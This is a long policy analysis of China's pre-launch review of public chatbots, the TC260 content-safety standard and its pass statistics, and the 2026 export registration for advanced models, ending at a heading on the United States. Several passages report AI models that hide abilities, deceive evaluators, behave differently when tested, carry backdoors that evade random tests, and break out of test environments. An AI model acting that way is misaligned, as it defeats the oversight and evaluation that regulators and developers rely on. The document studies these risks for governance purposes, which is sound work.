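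Companies may also struggle to find out whether the rule applies to them, because the exemption for business applications is unclear. Industry insiders told Bit Wise that officials interpret "public-facing" fairly broadly and may include some products meant only for business customers. Two years later, Sabio still recommends a case-by-case assessment for such products. China has no single national checklist, so a company must ask its own provincial office what to submit.

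Hogue-Spears defends the system, arguing that the review is intrusive but its requirements are public and companies can plan around them, whereas the American government influenced releases in June 2026 through requests and emergency measures. This is half right, because the technical standard specifies what a company should test but not how many rounds to expect, when an answer will come or exactly where the rule's boundary lies.

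Bit Wise suggests that the burden of review could push some companies towards business customers, since public products face much higher hurdles, or lead them to launch abroad while they wait for a Chinese decision. Both predictions are reasonable, but Bit Wise gives no figures to support them. If they are right, the review would push some AI products beyond its reach without making them safer.

Foreign companies face additional obstacles. They need a suitable Chinese entity to apply and must document overseas training data in detail. Yin and colleagues report that the CAC tends to review products more cautiously if they rely on foreign cloud services, partly because those services fall outside Chinese jurisdiction and often lack the required content controls. Still, the CAC announced in July 2026 that Apple Intelligence, the AI system on Apple's devices, had completed a filing for phones.

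One lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling to keep up with the filings and was considering sorting models by risk, so that only a smaller, high-risk group would need the full review. The CAC had relaxed its security assessments for data exports that spring, partly because of a similar backlog. In August 2024 its head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to streamline the filing process for large models and reduce companies' compliance costs.

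The lighter registration is the clearest easing of the rules so far, sparing hundreds of companies a full review. Eligibility depends on whether officials have already examined the underlying model, not on how dangerous the product is, so a system meant to prevent catastrophes would need to sort products differently. For example, a harmless small model that a company has fine-tuned itself may face a heavier procedure than a powerful agent built on an unchanged, filed model.

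### Penalties and enforcement

The authorities were already restricting access to chatbots before the Measures took effect. Zhang recounts that in early 2023 officials told the technology companies Tencent and Ant Group not to offer access to ChatGPT. Apple later removed more than a hundred similar apps from its Chinese store on government orders.

According to Sabio, a provider that skips the filing today risks official interviews, warnings, orders to fix the problem, suspension of the AI function and removal of the whole app, as well as penalties under China's laws on cybersecurity, data and personal information. The threat of removal probably matters most to a consumer service, because removal cuts off its users at once. Yin and colleagues think removal is most likely for services that have many users or generate illegal content.

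The checks widened on 1 September 2025, when China began requiring providers to label AI-generated material with notices that users can see or hear and with hidden data in the file. App stores may ask for proof of this before they list a service. The stores were already asking for filing numbers, and Yin and colleagues describe them as deputies that verify compliance.

In 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) made missing filings and registrations one target of a nationwide campaign against abuses in AI applications. The CAC reported in July that the first phase had dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products and removed more than 6 million pieces of illegal information. By comparison, fewer than 1,600 services and applications had completed a filing or registration by the end of June. The reported total combines missing filings with other offences, such as weak filters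 or missing labels, but it suggests that a great many AI products reach users without a review and that officials deal with them afterwards.

Criminal law can also apply. Yin and colleagues report that prosecutors have charged the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, over pornographic content that the AI generated. Companion services that imitate people now also need a security assessment by the CAC once they reach certain thresholds, such as one million registered users, which can happen long after launch.

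These examples all concern content or missing paperwork. None involves a company that hid a dangerous capability, which is unsurprising because the review does not focus on finding such capabilities.

### The six questions

1. **What does it regulate?** Generative AI services for the public in mainland China. Officials examine the model, but the filing belongs to a particular service. Apple Intelligence, for example, first completed a filing for phones, and on 9 November 2026 Yicai reported another that added tablets and laptops.
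2. **What triggers the duty?** The same public-opinion trigger as in the 2022 rules, which officials apply to public generative AI in general. Neither training compute nor dangerous capability plays a part.
3. **When does it fall due?** In practice before public launch, although Article 17 does not say so. By then the company has already trained the model and may have used it internally for months.
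4. **What does the company hand over?** A self-assessment, its rules for labelling data, its blocked keywords and test questions, details of the model and its training data, and working test accounts. The practitioners' accounts do not mention handing over the weights.
5. **Who tests, and for what?** The company first, then CAC officials or organizations working for them, mainly for content security.
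6. **Can the state refuse, and can the company appeal?** Officials can withhold acceptance until the model satisfies them, with no guaranteed time limit. Article 17 provides no appeal.

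## The security standard that models are tested against

Before a company files a chatbot, it has to test the model against a technical standard from TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards. Wang Jingtao, a deputy director of the CAC, chairs the committee, according to a conference agenda from SESEC (2026), a European project that follows Chinese standardization. The CAC decides on filings, so one of its officials also leads the body that defines what counts as a safe model.

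The standard has two versions. TC260 released the first, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), in February 2024 as technical document TC260-003. The second, GB/T 45654-2025, is a national standard with the same title. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China (2025) issued it in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Some of the companies whose models are tested against the standard helped to write this version, including Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek.

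The "T" in GB/T marks a recommended standard. But companies must submit keyword lists and test questions with their filings, so AI Safety in China (2025), a newsletter from Concordia AI, describes the standard as a de facto requirement. CSET, the Georgetown University center that translated the standard, says it is unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese AI companies compete so fiercely.

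### What counts as unsafe

In both versions of the standard, an answer passes if it contains none of 31 listed risks, which fall into five groups. The standard sets a minimum number of test questions for every risk, but a minimum number of blocked keywords only for the risks in the first two groups.

| Group | Risks | What they include | Keywords per risk | Test questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
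| Violations of "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography, spreading harmful falsehoods | 200 | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Bias by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation or health | 100 | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, disclosing trade secrets, unfair competition | No minimum | 20 |
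| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Endangering health, defamation, invading privacy, using someone's likeness without permission | No minimum | 20 |
| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine, counselling and finance | No minimum | 20 |

Many of these risks would worry a regulator anywhere. The first group is the most political and gets the most keywords. All 31 risks are faults in what a service produces, not abilities that a model might have. The first group ends with a catch-all for "other content prohibited by laws", which a company could use to test whether the model will explain how to make a pathogen, but the standard doesn't require that test.

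### Checks on the training data

Before a company collects data from a source, such as a website or a public dataset, it must sample the content. It may not collect from the source if more than 5 percent of the sample is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains a risk from the first four groups. After collecting the data, the company must sample it and apply the same limit.

After that, the company must filter all the data. People then review at least 4,000 random items of each type (text, images, audio and video), and at least 96 percent must be free of forbidden material. Automated tools check at least 10 percent of the data of each type, and at least 98 percent of that must be clean. A large training set could pass both checks and still contain a great deal of forbidden material, so the filtering reduces what a model learns about banned subjects but doesn't eliminate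 it. The filtering also does little to keep out dangerous expertise. A technical paper on viruses would probably pass, because it contains no incitement or insults.

Other rules concern where the data came from. Companies need licences for open datasets, contracts for purchased data and records of consent for personal information. They must draw on several sources for each language, and combine any foreign data with Chinese data in a "reasonable" proportion, which the standard does not define. A sentence in TC260's 2024 version also banned training on information that China blocks under its internet laws, but the 2025 version omits it.

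AI Safety in China describes two companion standards from April 2025 that add detail on data. One covers filtering data for the same 31 risks. The other covers the examples that people label to teach a model how to respond, and requires at least 200 safety examples per risk. Its draft required 30 percent of all labelled examples to be about safety, but the final version requires only 3 percent.

### Keywords and test questions

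Each company must build a list of at least 10,000 keywords and update it at least once a week. The minimums in the table add up to 2,500, so companies choose most of the list themselves. They can use it to filter training data, screen what users type and check answers. The 2024 version of the standard required companies to take measures such as suspending service to anyone who entered forbidden material three times in a row or five times in a day. Companies now set their own limit and announce it.

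The company writes at least 2,000 questions for the main test of the model, covering all 31 risks in every language and medium the service supports, and updates them monthly. The 2025 standard requires two rounds of testing. In each, the company draws at least 1,000 questions at random and puts them to the model. People judge the answers in one round, while keyword filters and classification models, which sort text into categories, check them in the other. At least 90 percent of the answers in each round must be free of all 31 risks. The 2024 version had three rounds because it put keyword filters and classification models in separate rounds.

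A model can pass with a failure rate of up to 10 percent, but a public chatbot should give far fewer bad answers in ordinary conversation because the test questions target the listed risks. The standard also defines the tested content as the model's direct output, before any further processing, and the finished service adds filters.

A more serious weakness is that companies can train a model on the same questions they use to test it. The standard suggests tuning a model on questions known to produce risky answers and then testing it again, but it does not require the final test to use questions the model has not trained on. A good score may therefore show only that the model has learned its company's own questions.

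### What a model must refuse, and what it must answer

A separate test measures refusals, using two more sets of at least 500 questions each. The first set contains questions that the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination groups. The company tests the model on at least 300 of these questions, and the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those tested.

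The second set contains questions the model must not refuse. They cover China's political system, beliefs, image, culture, customs, ethnic groups, geography, history and heroic martyrs, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The company again draws at least 300, and the model may refuse no more than 5 percent of them. Without this test, a company could pass by making its chatbot avoid every subject close to politics. A general chatbot must therefore be able to discuss Chinese history acceptably. For a specialized model, the company may leave out subjects the model does not cover, but must then add them to the questions the model should refuse.

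This pair of tests is well designed, and the same approach could be used for purposes other than censorship. A regulator worried about biological weapons, for example, could require a model to refuse dangerous requests but still answer a student's questions about viruses.

### Who runs the tests

The company is responsible for the assessment. Under the 2024 version, it could do the work itself or hire an outside agency. An in-house report needed signatures from the company's legal representative, the person in charge of the assessment and the person in charge of its legal part, though the legal representative could also fill one of the other roles. Hiring an agency is now common, and China Briefing (2026), a business consultancy's publication, reports quotes of 15,000 to 80,000 yuan (about $2,000 to $11,000) per generative AI filing for assessment and filing services. An agency paid to get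 a client through the filing has little reason to look hard for faults.

Under the 2024 rules, a failed item did not automatically disqualify a filing. The company could mark the item "does not conform" and explain why and how it planned to comply. The report's conclusion would then be that the model partially met the requirements, and officials had to decide whether that was enough. Officials' own test questions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how closely officials follow the standard.

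Because each company writes its own questions, a 93 percent score at one cannot be compared with 93 percent at another. The government may be trying to fix this. In July 2026, a research center under the industry ministry began recruiting companies and experts to build a shared benchmark (Chen, 2026, *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*). The benchmark will cover 31 risks in five categories, the same numbers as in the standard, which the center helped draft. The plans include attempts to "jailbreak" models, or trick them into ignoring their safeguards. The benchmark will measure six qualities, including content safety, fairness and privacy, but not dangerous capabilities.

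### What a 90 percent pass mark can detect

Suppose a company draws 1,000 questions at random from a very large set, and the model passes if it gives no more than 100 bad answers. The chance of passing depends on the model's true failure rate across the whole set. The last column assumes the two rounds are independent.

| True failure rate | Chance of passing one round | Chance of passing both rounds |
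|---|---|---|
| 8% | About 99 in 100 | About 98 in 100 |
| 10% | About 53 in 100 | About 28 in 100 |
| 12% | About 3 in 100 | Less than 1 in 1,000 |

The test therefore very reliably separates a model that fails 8 percent of questions from one that fails 12 percent. It is even more reliable with the smallest permitted set of 2,000 questions, because each round then covers half the set. A model that fails 12 percent of those questions would pass a single round only about 4 times in 1,000. For common faults, such as stereotypes or pornographic answers, the test is a sound way to tell whether a model is above or below a limit.

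The pass mark applies to the total, however, so a model can do very badly on one risk and still pass. If a company writes 2,000 questions, of which the minimum 50 concern separatism, a model that fails all 50 but nothing else has a failure rate of 2.5 percent and passes easily. It could also pass the refusal test. If 20 of the 500 questions that the model must refuse concern separatism and it answers all of them, a draw of 300 will contain about 12, and the limit is 15, so the model would pass about 95 percent of the time. Officials would surely notice a chatbot that always promoted separatism, because they look for that, but they would be much less likely to notice a complete failure on a subject they do not ask about.

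Rare faults are harder to find. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions, one round of 1,000 questions has about a 9.5 percent chance of revealing it, and both rounds together have about an 18 percent chance. If the answer did appear, it would count as only one of the 100 failures the model is allowed. A tester would need to ask about 30,000 questions for a 95 percent chance of seeing one such answer. A service that answers millions of questions a day would produce hundreds of them, which may be tolerable if they are insults but not if they are working instructions for a weapon.

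These figures also hold only if the test questions resemble the ones that set off the fault. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase, which random questions will almost never include. The 2025 version requires companies to inspect their models for backdoors regularly. But the assessor only reviews the company's inspection plans and records, and the standard includes no test of whether the inspections work.

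### Cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control

The 2024 version mentioned catastrophic risks in a single sentence. It told companies to pay attention to AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. The standard included no test for these risks. The sentence was in chapter 4, but the required assessment covered only chapters 5 to 8, so a company could ignore it and still report full compliance.

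*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)* (2024), the draft national standard of May 2024, replaced even that sentence with an overview of cybersecurity, data security and personal information. AI Safety in China points out that the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, did not restore it. The final standard contains no test of whether a model can carry out a cyberattack, help to make a biological weapon or escape human control. Its cybersecurity rules protect the model from attackers, for example by requiring companies to watch for malicious inputs and fix flaws in their code.

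The companion documents come closer to addressing these risks, but mostly don't include tests for them. TC260's September 2025 guide to emergencies involving AI does not explicitly address frontier risks, according to AI Safety in China. The committee's draft ethics guidelines of April 2026 list weakened human control as one of five main risks, according to Digital Policy Alert. In July 2026, TC260 published a draft method for sorting AI applications into five levels of risk, partly by how capable and autonomous they are. China Briefing suggests that stricter filing or licensing duties could later apply to the higher levels. That would be a significant change, because capability currently plays no part in deciding who must file.

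TC260 set up a working group on AI security in spring 2026, led by Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory. SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026) describes two mandatory standards in preparation, one for companion chatbots and one for agents, which can operate software and carry out tasks for a user. The agent standard would require activity logs, an emergency shutdown and human intervention in high-risk operations. These are safeguards against losing control of a system, but having a shutdown button does not show whether a model would try to get around it. Some participants objected that the definition of an agent was still unclear and that binding rules could hinder innovation.

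The group's agenda also covered code generation, government use of large models and the protection of minors. None of the titles SESEC lists mentions biological weapons, offensive hacking or loss of control, though the drafts may cover topics that their titles don't mention.

TC260, the committee that wrote the content test, knows about dangers that the test cannot detect. Its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a separate guidance document, warns of models that deceive evaluators and hide their abilities, and of agents that launch cyberattacks on their own initiative.

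### How a capability evaluation differs

In November 2025 CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank, published an evaluation of AI models that write computer code, together with a 58-page report on AI safety. According to AI Safety in China, CAICT examined whether the models had safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks and found that most did not have enough. This evaluation is more relevant to catastrophic risk than anything in GB/T 45654-2025, but it still mainly tests whether a model refuses harmful requests. In a full capability evaluation, testers give the model tools and a simulated computer network, let it work through an attack over many steps, and record how far it gets. TC260's framework reports that advanced models have repeatedly completed such simulations on their own, and have also broken out of test environments and connected to outside networks.

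A chatbot can pass the Chinese content test even if it gives a forbidden answer to one question in ten. But if a model broke into a simulated network in one attempt out of ten, evaluators testing for hacking ability would conclude that it had that ability, because an attacker can keep trying. They would also want to try different tools and instructions before concluding that a model lacked the ability, whereas the content standard requires only questions chosen at random from a prepared list.

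Capability evaluations, however, cost more per model and have no obvious pass mark, so somebody must still decide how much hacking ability is too much. A model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. According to AI Safety in China, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai gave models scenarios with hints that they were being evaluated, and found that more capable models were more likely to change their behavior to appear safe. The Chinese content test has the same problem, and its long lists of questions about subversion and separatism are probably easy to recognize.

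## Open-weight models and China's 2026 export registration

The pre-launch review applies only to generative AI services offered to the public in mainland China. It excludes internal tools and, as The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* explains, research and development that the public cannot use. Publishing a model's weights also appears to fall outside the review. Weights generate nothing until someone runs them, so a company that only posts them is not yet offering a service.

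Only those who run the model for the Chinese public must file, so a foreign company, university laboratory or criminal group that runs the weights on its own computers does not have to.

### Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model. Hogue-Spears wrote that month that the model already scored near the top on tests of coding and agent tasks. No Chinese company had yet matched Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose hacking ability had worried officials in Washington and Beijing, but the gap was closing fast.

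There is no public evidence that officials tested K3 for dangerous capabilities before Moonshot released it. *China's Mythos Moment*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, is a staff debate about how Beijing will handle a Chinese model as capable as Mythos. One contributor writes that K3, like Z.ai's earlier GLM-5.2, seemingly came out without close scrutiny, and that the government does not seem to monitor new models for cyber or biological capabilities.

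This is an outsider's impression. The same contributor thinks developers talk to regulators regularly and would probably seek informal approval for a model with alarming abilities, because they fear a crackdown afterwards. Moonshot may therefore have discussed K3 with officials privately. But no known formal procedure required a capability test, and nobody has reported an informal one.

If Moonshot also offers K3 to the Chinese public through its own chatbot, that service needs a content review. The review would do little to make the downloadable weights safer, because many of the required safeguards, such as keyword filters, run on the company's servers and don't come with the weights.

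### A veto over services, not models

The consultancy Trivium China wrote in *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (8 July 2026) that none of China's regulatory mechanisms gave officials a standard way to block a model before its release or to decide who could have access to it. This seems to contradict the evidence that the CAC can hold back a chatbot until its answers are satisfactory.

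Both are right, because launching a chatbot and releasing a model are different acts. A company needs a filing number to open a chatbot in China, and app stores help enforce that requirement. It can post model weights without a number or an app store, so officials have no approval to withhold.

Trivium's word "standard" matters because the Chinese government can intervene without a routine procedure. In April 2026, for example, the state planning agency ordered Meta to unwind its completed purchase, for roughly $2 billion, of the AI agent start-up Manus. A government that can reverse a deal of that size could surely stop a domestic company from publishing a model's weights if it knew in time, but officials had no routine way of learning that a release was coming.

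China already had export controls that applied to AI. *AI 企业出海（三）*, by 刘, 蒋 and colleagues (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, describes two parallel systems. One is a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a licence. The other controls dual-use goods, technologies and services, meaning those with both civilian and military uses. The lawyers noted in April that officials had been examining transfers of core AI technology more closely since 2025. The catalogue could become a check on open-weight models if the government added entries that described them.

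### The talks in June and July

On 7 July, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the previous month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai were among the companies present. *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026) reports that the discussions covered both open and closed models, including unreleased ones. They also covered penalties for leaking or stealing the technology, possibly as a national security offence, and limits on who could fund Chinese AI start-ups.

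The government had not decided anything at that stage. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* points out that the public record consisted of reported meetings and one unofficial proposal from a roundtable of legal scholars. The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

Trivium thought Beijing wanted something like the American government's influence over the release of dangerous models, but faced an awkward choice. Chinese models were spreading abroad because they were cheap and good enough for many tasks, and cutting off new releases could ruin that advantage. But if a Chinese company published the weights of a model as capable as Mythos, American attackers without access to the best American models could use it against China. They could also use it against other countries, which might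 then blame China.

In mid-July, four ChinaTalk staff members estimated how Beijing would treat the first such model. One gave a 65 percent chance to staged access, in which ministries and trusted companies would get the model first and the public later. Another thought officials would most likely restrict the model to the government and its developer. None thought a release with minimal intervention was the single most likely outcome, although one rated it as likely as staged access.

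### Announcement No. 48

The commerce and science ministries formally responded on 16 October 2026 by issuing Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). Its two parts have very different legal force.

The first part is a draft revision of the export catalogue. It would add 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and 5 in biomedicine. It would ban companies from exporting 14 of them and require a licence for the other 26. The ministries asked for comments by 15 November.

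The second part took effect immediately. Until a revised catalogue comes into force, companies must register with the commerce ministry before they export any technology on the draft list. The duty applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add other cases by notice. Companies must also register exports that were under way on 16 October.

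The ministry's spokesperson said registration would help officials understand the demand for technology exports and guard against risks. The spokesperson also called the revision routine and not aimed at any country. This description is hard to reconcile with the summer's talks about foreign access, but the ministries have revised the catalogue repeatedly since 2001.

Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) quotes the draft's thresholds from the annex. The table combines them with the cyber items that the spokesperson named.

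| Technology | Scope or threshold in the draft | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | At least 10^26 training operations, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten | Licence |
| Agents | Tasks of at least 20 steps, at least 60 agents working at once, at least 200 tools | Licence |
| Computing clusters | More than 10,000 accelerator cards, the chips that train AI | Licence |
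| AI chip design | Chips at 14 nanometres or below | Licence |
| AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities | Not given by the spokesperson | Licence |
| AI-driven creation and mutation of malicious code | Not given by the spokesperson | Ban |
| Models trained on China's "core data" and then offered as a service | Any size | Ban |

"Core data" is a category in Chinese law for the data most important to national security and the economy. In an item unrelated to AI, the draft would also ban exports of techniques for genetically modifying pathogens or enhancing their traits, according to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026).

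### Which models the draft would catch

A large model needs to meet only one of the three thresholds. Parameters are essentially a model's weights, and many large models use only a fraction of them, the active parameters, for each token (a word or piece of a word). As a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token. The following models are hypothetical.

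| Total parameters | Active parameters per token | Training tokens | Approximate training operations | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 trillion | 50 billion | 30 trillion | 9 × 10^24 | Caught by its size |
| 1 trillion | 500 billion | 40 trillion | 1.2 × 10^26 | Caught by its training compute |
| 1 trillion | 30 billion | 20 trillion | 3.6 × 10^24 | Caught only if it ranks in the top ten |

The first model uses less than a tenth of the compute threshold but still needs a licence. Its developer could avoid the size threshold by building a slightly smaller model. The compute threshold probably matters least of the three for Chinese companies at present, because American chip controls restrict the hardware they can buy. Outsiders would struggle to check this because, according to ChinaTalk, nobody has reliable estimates of how much AI computing power China has.

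The top-ten threshold is closer to a test of capability, which neither of the CAC's procedures uses as a trigger. Under the annex, a model meets the threshold if it ranks among the world's ten best on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export. This is awkward for a new open-weight model, because posting the weights is the export, and independent testers often rank a model only after its release. The company would have to predict the model's ranking unless it had already offered the model through an online service.

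The ranking also changes as competitors improve, so a model that needs a licence in March might not need one in September, even though it would be just as dangerous. If American companies held all ten places, this threshold would apply to no Chinese models. Public rankings measure general ability, so a small model that was unusually good at hacking could be exempt unless one of the cyber items covered it.

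Although K3 may well have met the top-ten test in July, the draft would not cover it, because the ministries exclude technology already public through open-source release or academic papers. Moonshot's later models would need a new assessment.

The ministries do not name any models or companies, and the spokesperson said exporters must judge for themselves whether a technology is on the list. The companies' registrations are therefore some of the first evidence of how they interpret the list. DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered by 22 October, six days after the announcement, according to a state media account relayed in 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). The next day, MiniMax told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its registration covered the open-source release and overseas licensing of certain recently released and forthcoming models, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续*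 (2026).

Registration does not prove that the models cross a threshold. A publicly listed company has good reason to register when in doubt, and MiniMax included models it had already released. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was also available for download by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). The state media account did not mention Z.ai, which may have registered without publicity or decided it did not need to.

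### The easiest licence for the release that nobody can undo

A restricted model can leave China in several ways, and the draft treats them very differently.

| How a company provides a restricted model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through a programming interface (API), website, app or other online service | No export licence |
| As a light version that runs on the user's own device | No export licence |
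| By publishing the weights for the first time | Automatic licence or similar easing |
| On the company's own cloud servers abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| On other servers abroad, such as a customer's | Ordinary export licence |

AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, suggests that these distinctions could let companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while Beijing watches transfers of sensitive technology more closely. The exemption for online services is also defensible on safety grounds, because the developer can still cut off a user who misuses the model. But it means the export rules would not stop a foreign attacker from using a restricted model through an API.

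The treatment of open weights is much harder to defend as protection against catastrophic risk. A company that installed a powerful model for one foreign bank would need an ordinary licence, while a company that released the same model's weights publicly could expect a licence almost automatically. The spokesperson said such exports should generally be able to go ahead as soon as the company reports them. The reasons are economic and diplomatic. The government wants to support open-source development, and Hogue-Spears calls open weights China's most successful strategy for distributing its models, especially in poorer countries.

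Even an automatic licence would give officials a record of the release before it happened, and the ministry could later remove open weights from the list of cases that qualify. Near-automatic licensing is still closer to the hands-off outcome than most of ChinaTalk's forecasters expected. However, their forecasts were about a Mythos-level model, and officials could make an exception for such a model.

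The cyber items might provide that exception. The spokesperson justified them by citing the danger that hostile groups could use AI-generated malicious code against critical infrastructure. Any general model that programs well enough can write such code. If the ban covers such models, it would stop companies from publishing the weights that most worry security officials. If it covers only specialized hacking tools, general models could still be exported with an automatic licence. The spokesperson did not say which reading is right, and the answer matters more for catastrophic risk than the compute threshold does.

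Companies have mostly welcomed the clarity. An unnamed founder of a start-up that sells to foreign businesses told the news service 财联社 (Cailian Press) that small companies had previously had to guess where the legal limits lay, and had held back abroad to be safe (*DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心*, 2026). In the same article, a brokerage analyst predicted that foreign customers would trust Chinese models more now that two leading developers had completed the process. Registration had taken less than a week, so neither source had an obvious reason to complain.

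The comment period closed on 15 November, but the registration duty continues until a revised catalogue takes effect. The announcement sets no date for that. The ministries had published no amended draft or final catalogue by 28 October, when Token Runner checked their website. It is unclear whether they have since changed the thresholds.

### An American number in a Chinese list

The 10^26 threshold first appeared in President Biden's 2023 executive order. The Chinese commerce ministry's spokesperson did not mention this figure but said that China had referred to common international practice when drafting the controls.

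Chinese officials could also study an American export rule from January 2025, in which the US Commerce Department added controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. A Chinese commerce ministry website hosts a May 2025 translation of the rule by the think tank CCID, whose translators hoped it would help the relevant Chinese departments. This does not show that the drafters of Announcement No. 48 used the translation, but a shared number as specific as 10^26 is unlikely to be a coincidence, so in this case China probably borrowed from the United States.

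The Chinese version is broader in some respects. It adds the size and ranking thresholds, and it covers new open-weight releases, although these can get a licence easily. The American rule covered only closed models.

### The six questions

1. **What does it regulate?** The transfer of listed technology out of China. It does not regulate launching a model at home or selling access to one online.
2. **What triggers the duty?** An export of anything on the draft list, including models that meet one of the three thresholds. The company decides whether its model qualifies.
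3. **When does it fall due?** Before the export. It is therefore the only one of the three Chinese procedures that clearly falls due before a company publishes open weights.
4. **What does the company hand over?** Mainly details of the exporter and recipient, the destination, the technology and its intended use, and the expected price. These questions suit a licensing deal better than a free file with no particular recipient. The announcement does not ask for test results or access to the model.
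5. **Who tests, and for what?** Nobody has to test anything.
6. **Can the state refuse, and can the company appeal?** Registration is not a licence, and the announcement gives no grounds for refusing it and no appeal. Under the proposed catalogue, officials could refuse a licence for a restricted technology.

### Turning the content review towards catastrophic risk

Hogue-Spears argues that China would need to add very little to its existing review to control a model like Mythos. Extending the security assessment from content to capabilities would require standards for what triggers a review and what evidence developers must file, but no new legal theory. Companies could then disclose advanced cyber and autonomous abilities in the existing filing. Officials could require another review after a company retrained the model or gave it new tools, and could set conditions on who may use it.

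Much of this is right for a public chatbot. A new chapter in the test standard could add hacking tests without a new agency or a new form. Chinese law has also tended to grow through additions to existing rules. In 2025, China amended its Cybersecurity Law rather than passing a separate AI law. The amendment added an article that calls for stronger risk prevention and safety supervision of AI but does not set out detailed duties for companies.

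The trigger is a bigger obstacle because it is set by the CAC's rules, which a technical committee cannot extend to internal models or posted weights by publishing a standard. Officials could apply the rules more broadly in practice, as they did when they turned a filing duty for chatbots into something close to a licence. But a company does not need that kind of permission to post weights, so officials would need either a new rule or a direct order.

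The public-opinion trigger also covers too many harmless products, and giving each a full test of hacking ability would waste scarce expertise. Officials would need a way to pick out the few models that need this test. The thresholds in the export draft are a crude attempt at this.

It is also unclear who would do the testing. An official who can judge a model's answer about separatism may not know how to simulate an attack on a computer network. China has people with relevant skills, including those at CAICT who examined coding models for safeguards against cyberattacks. But ChinaTalk points out that everyone with the expertise to brief the government on frontier AI also has a stake in the AI race. A company's engineers have reason to play down a danger that might delay their product, and the security services might prefer to keep a model's hacking ability for themselves.

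In one of ChinaTalk's fictional scenarios, the CAC rewrites its registry rules to cover every major update and to require self-assessments for catastrophic cyber risk, while the intelligence ministry and the military supply the testers. The scenario shows how much would have to change, since its writers needed new rules and a new group of testers to make the story plausible, but it is not evidence of official plans.

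Official guidance shows that Chinese regulators take the dangers seriously. The second edition of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, sorts systems by intelligence and scale of use. It lists loss of control as a risk and recommends circuit breakers, which let people halt a system. The third edition followed in September 2026 and also addresses recursive self-improvement, in which an AI upgrades itself, according to The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026). In the same article, Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment describes a shift in 2026 from regulating what AI says to what it does. She cautions that neither China nor the United States seems ready for a real loss of control.

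The frameworks are good evidence that officials might want a capability review, but they only weakly suggest that one exists. The Legal 500 notes that the second edition is not legally binding, though it has influenced later rules. A company can ignore the edition's advice on circuit breakers and its chatbot can still pass the content test.

The ethics review that China introduced in March 2026 may be a more promising route, because it applies to AI activities more generally and not just to public services. According to The Legal 500, most organizations review their own work through an internal committee. Certain high-risk activities, including highly autonomous AI in safety-critical settings, may also need review by outside experts. This could bring scrutiny before launch, but an internal committee has the same conflict of interest as the company's engineers, and the listed activities do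 not clearly include training a general model that happens to be good at hacking.

In November 2026, Chinese officials said they were preparing safety standards for AI systems from development to deployment. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026), which summarizes reports by Bloomberg and others, names DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba among the companies likely to be covered. Officials also described planned laws on data, computing power and algorithms. If binding standards covered development, they would close part of the gap that K3 passed through. The reports give no text or timetable and leave unclear whether models would need approval before release.

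Some Chinese scholars seem to think new standards are not enough. The Chinese Academy of Social Sciences led the drafting of a model law that would create a dedicated AI regulator, set separate duties for foundation models (large general-purpose models that others build on) and require licences for high-risk AI activities. Another draft, by scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law, would strengthen governance of advanced systems and clarify liability. Neither draft has legal effect, and the national legislature has published no official draft, although it included AI in its work plans for 2025 and 2026.

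The scholars may want a single law for other reasons, such as consolidating scattered rules. But a licence for high-risk activities would cover a developer's work whether or not it offers a chatbot to the public, which a new test standard could not do.

The quickest improvement might be to connect China's two existing systems. The commerce ministry could require developers to submit capability tests with an export registration, and refuse automatic licences for models that showed dangerous abilities. The ministry would need outside technical help, and the government would have to accept that some of the country's most successful open-weight models might come out late or not at all.

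## The United States in June 2026: voluntary testing and an export order

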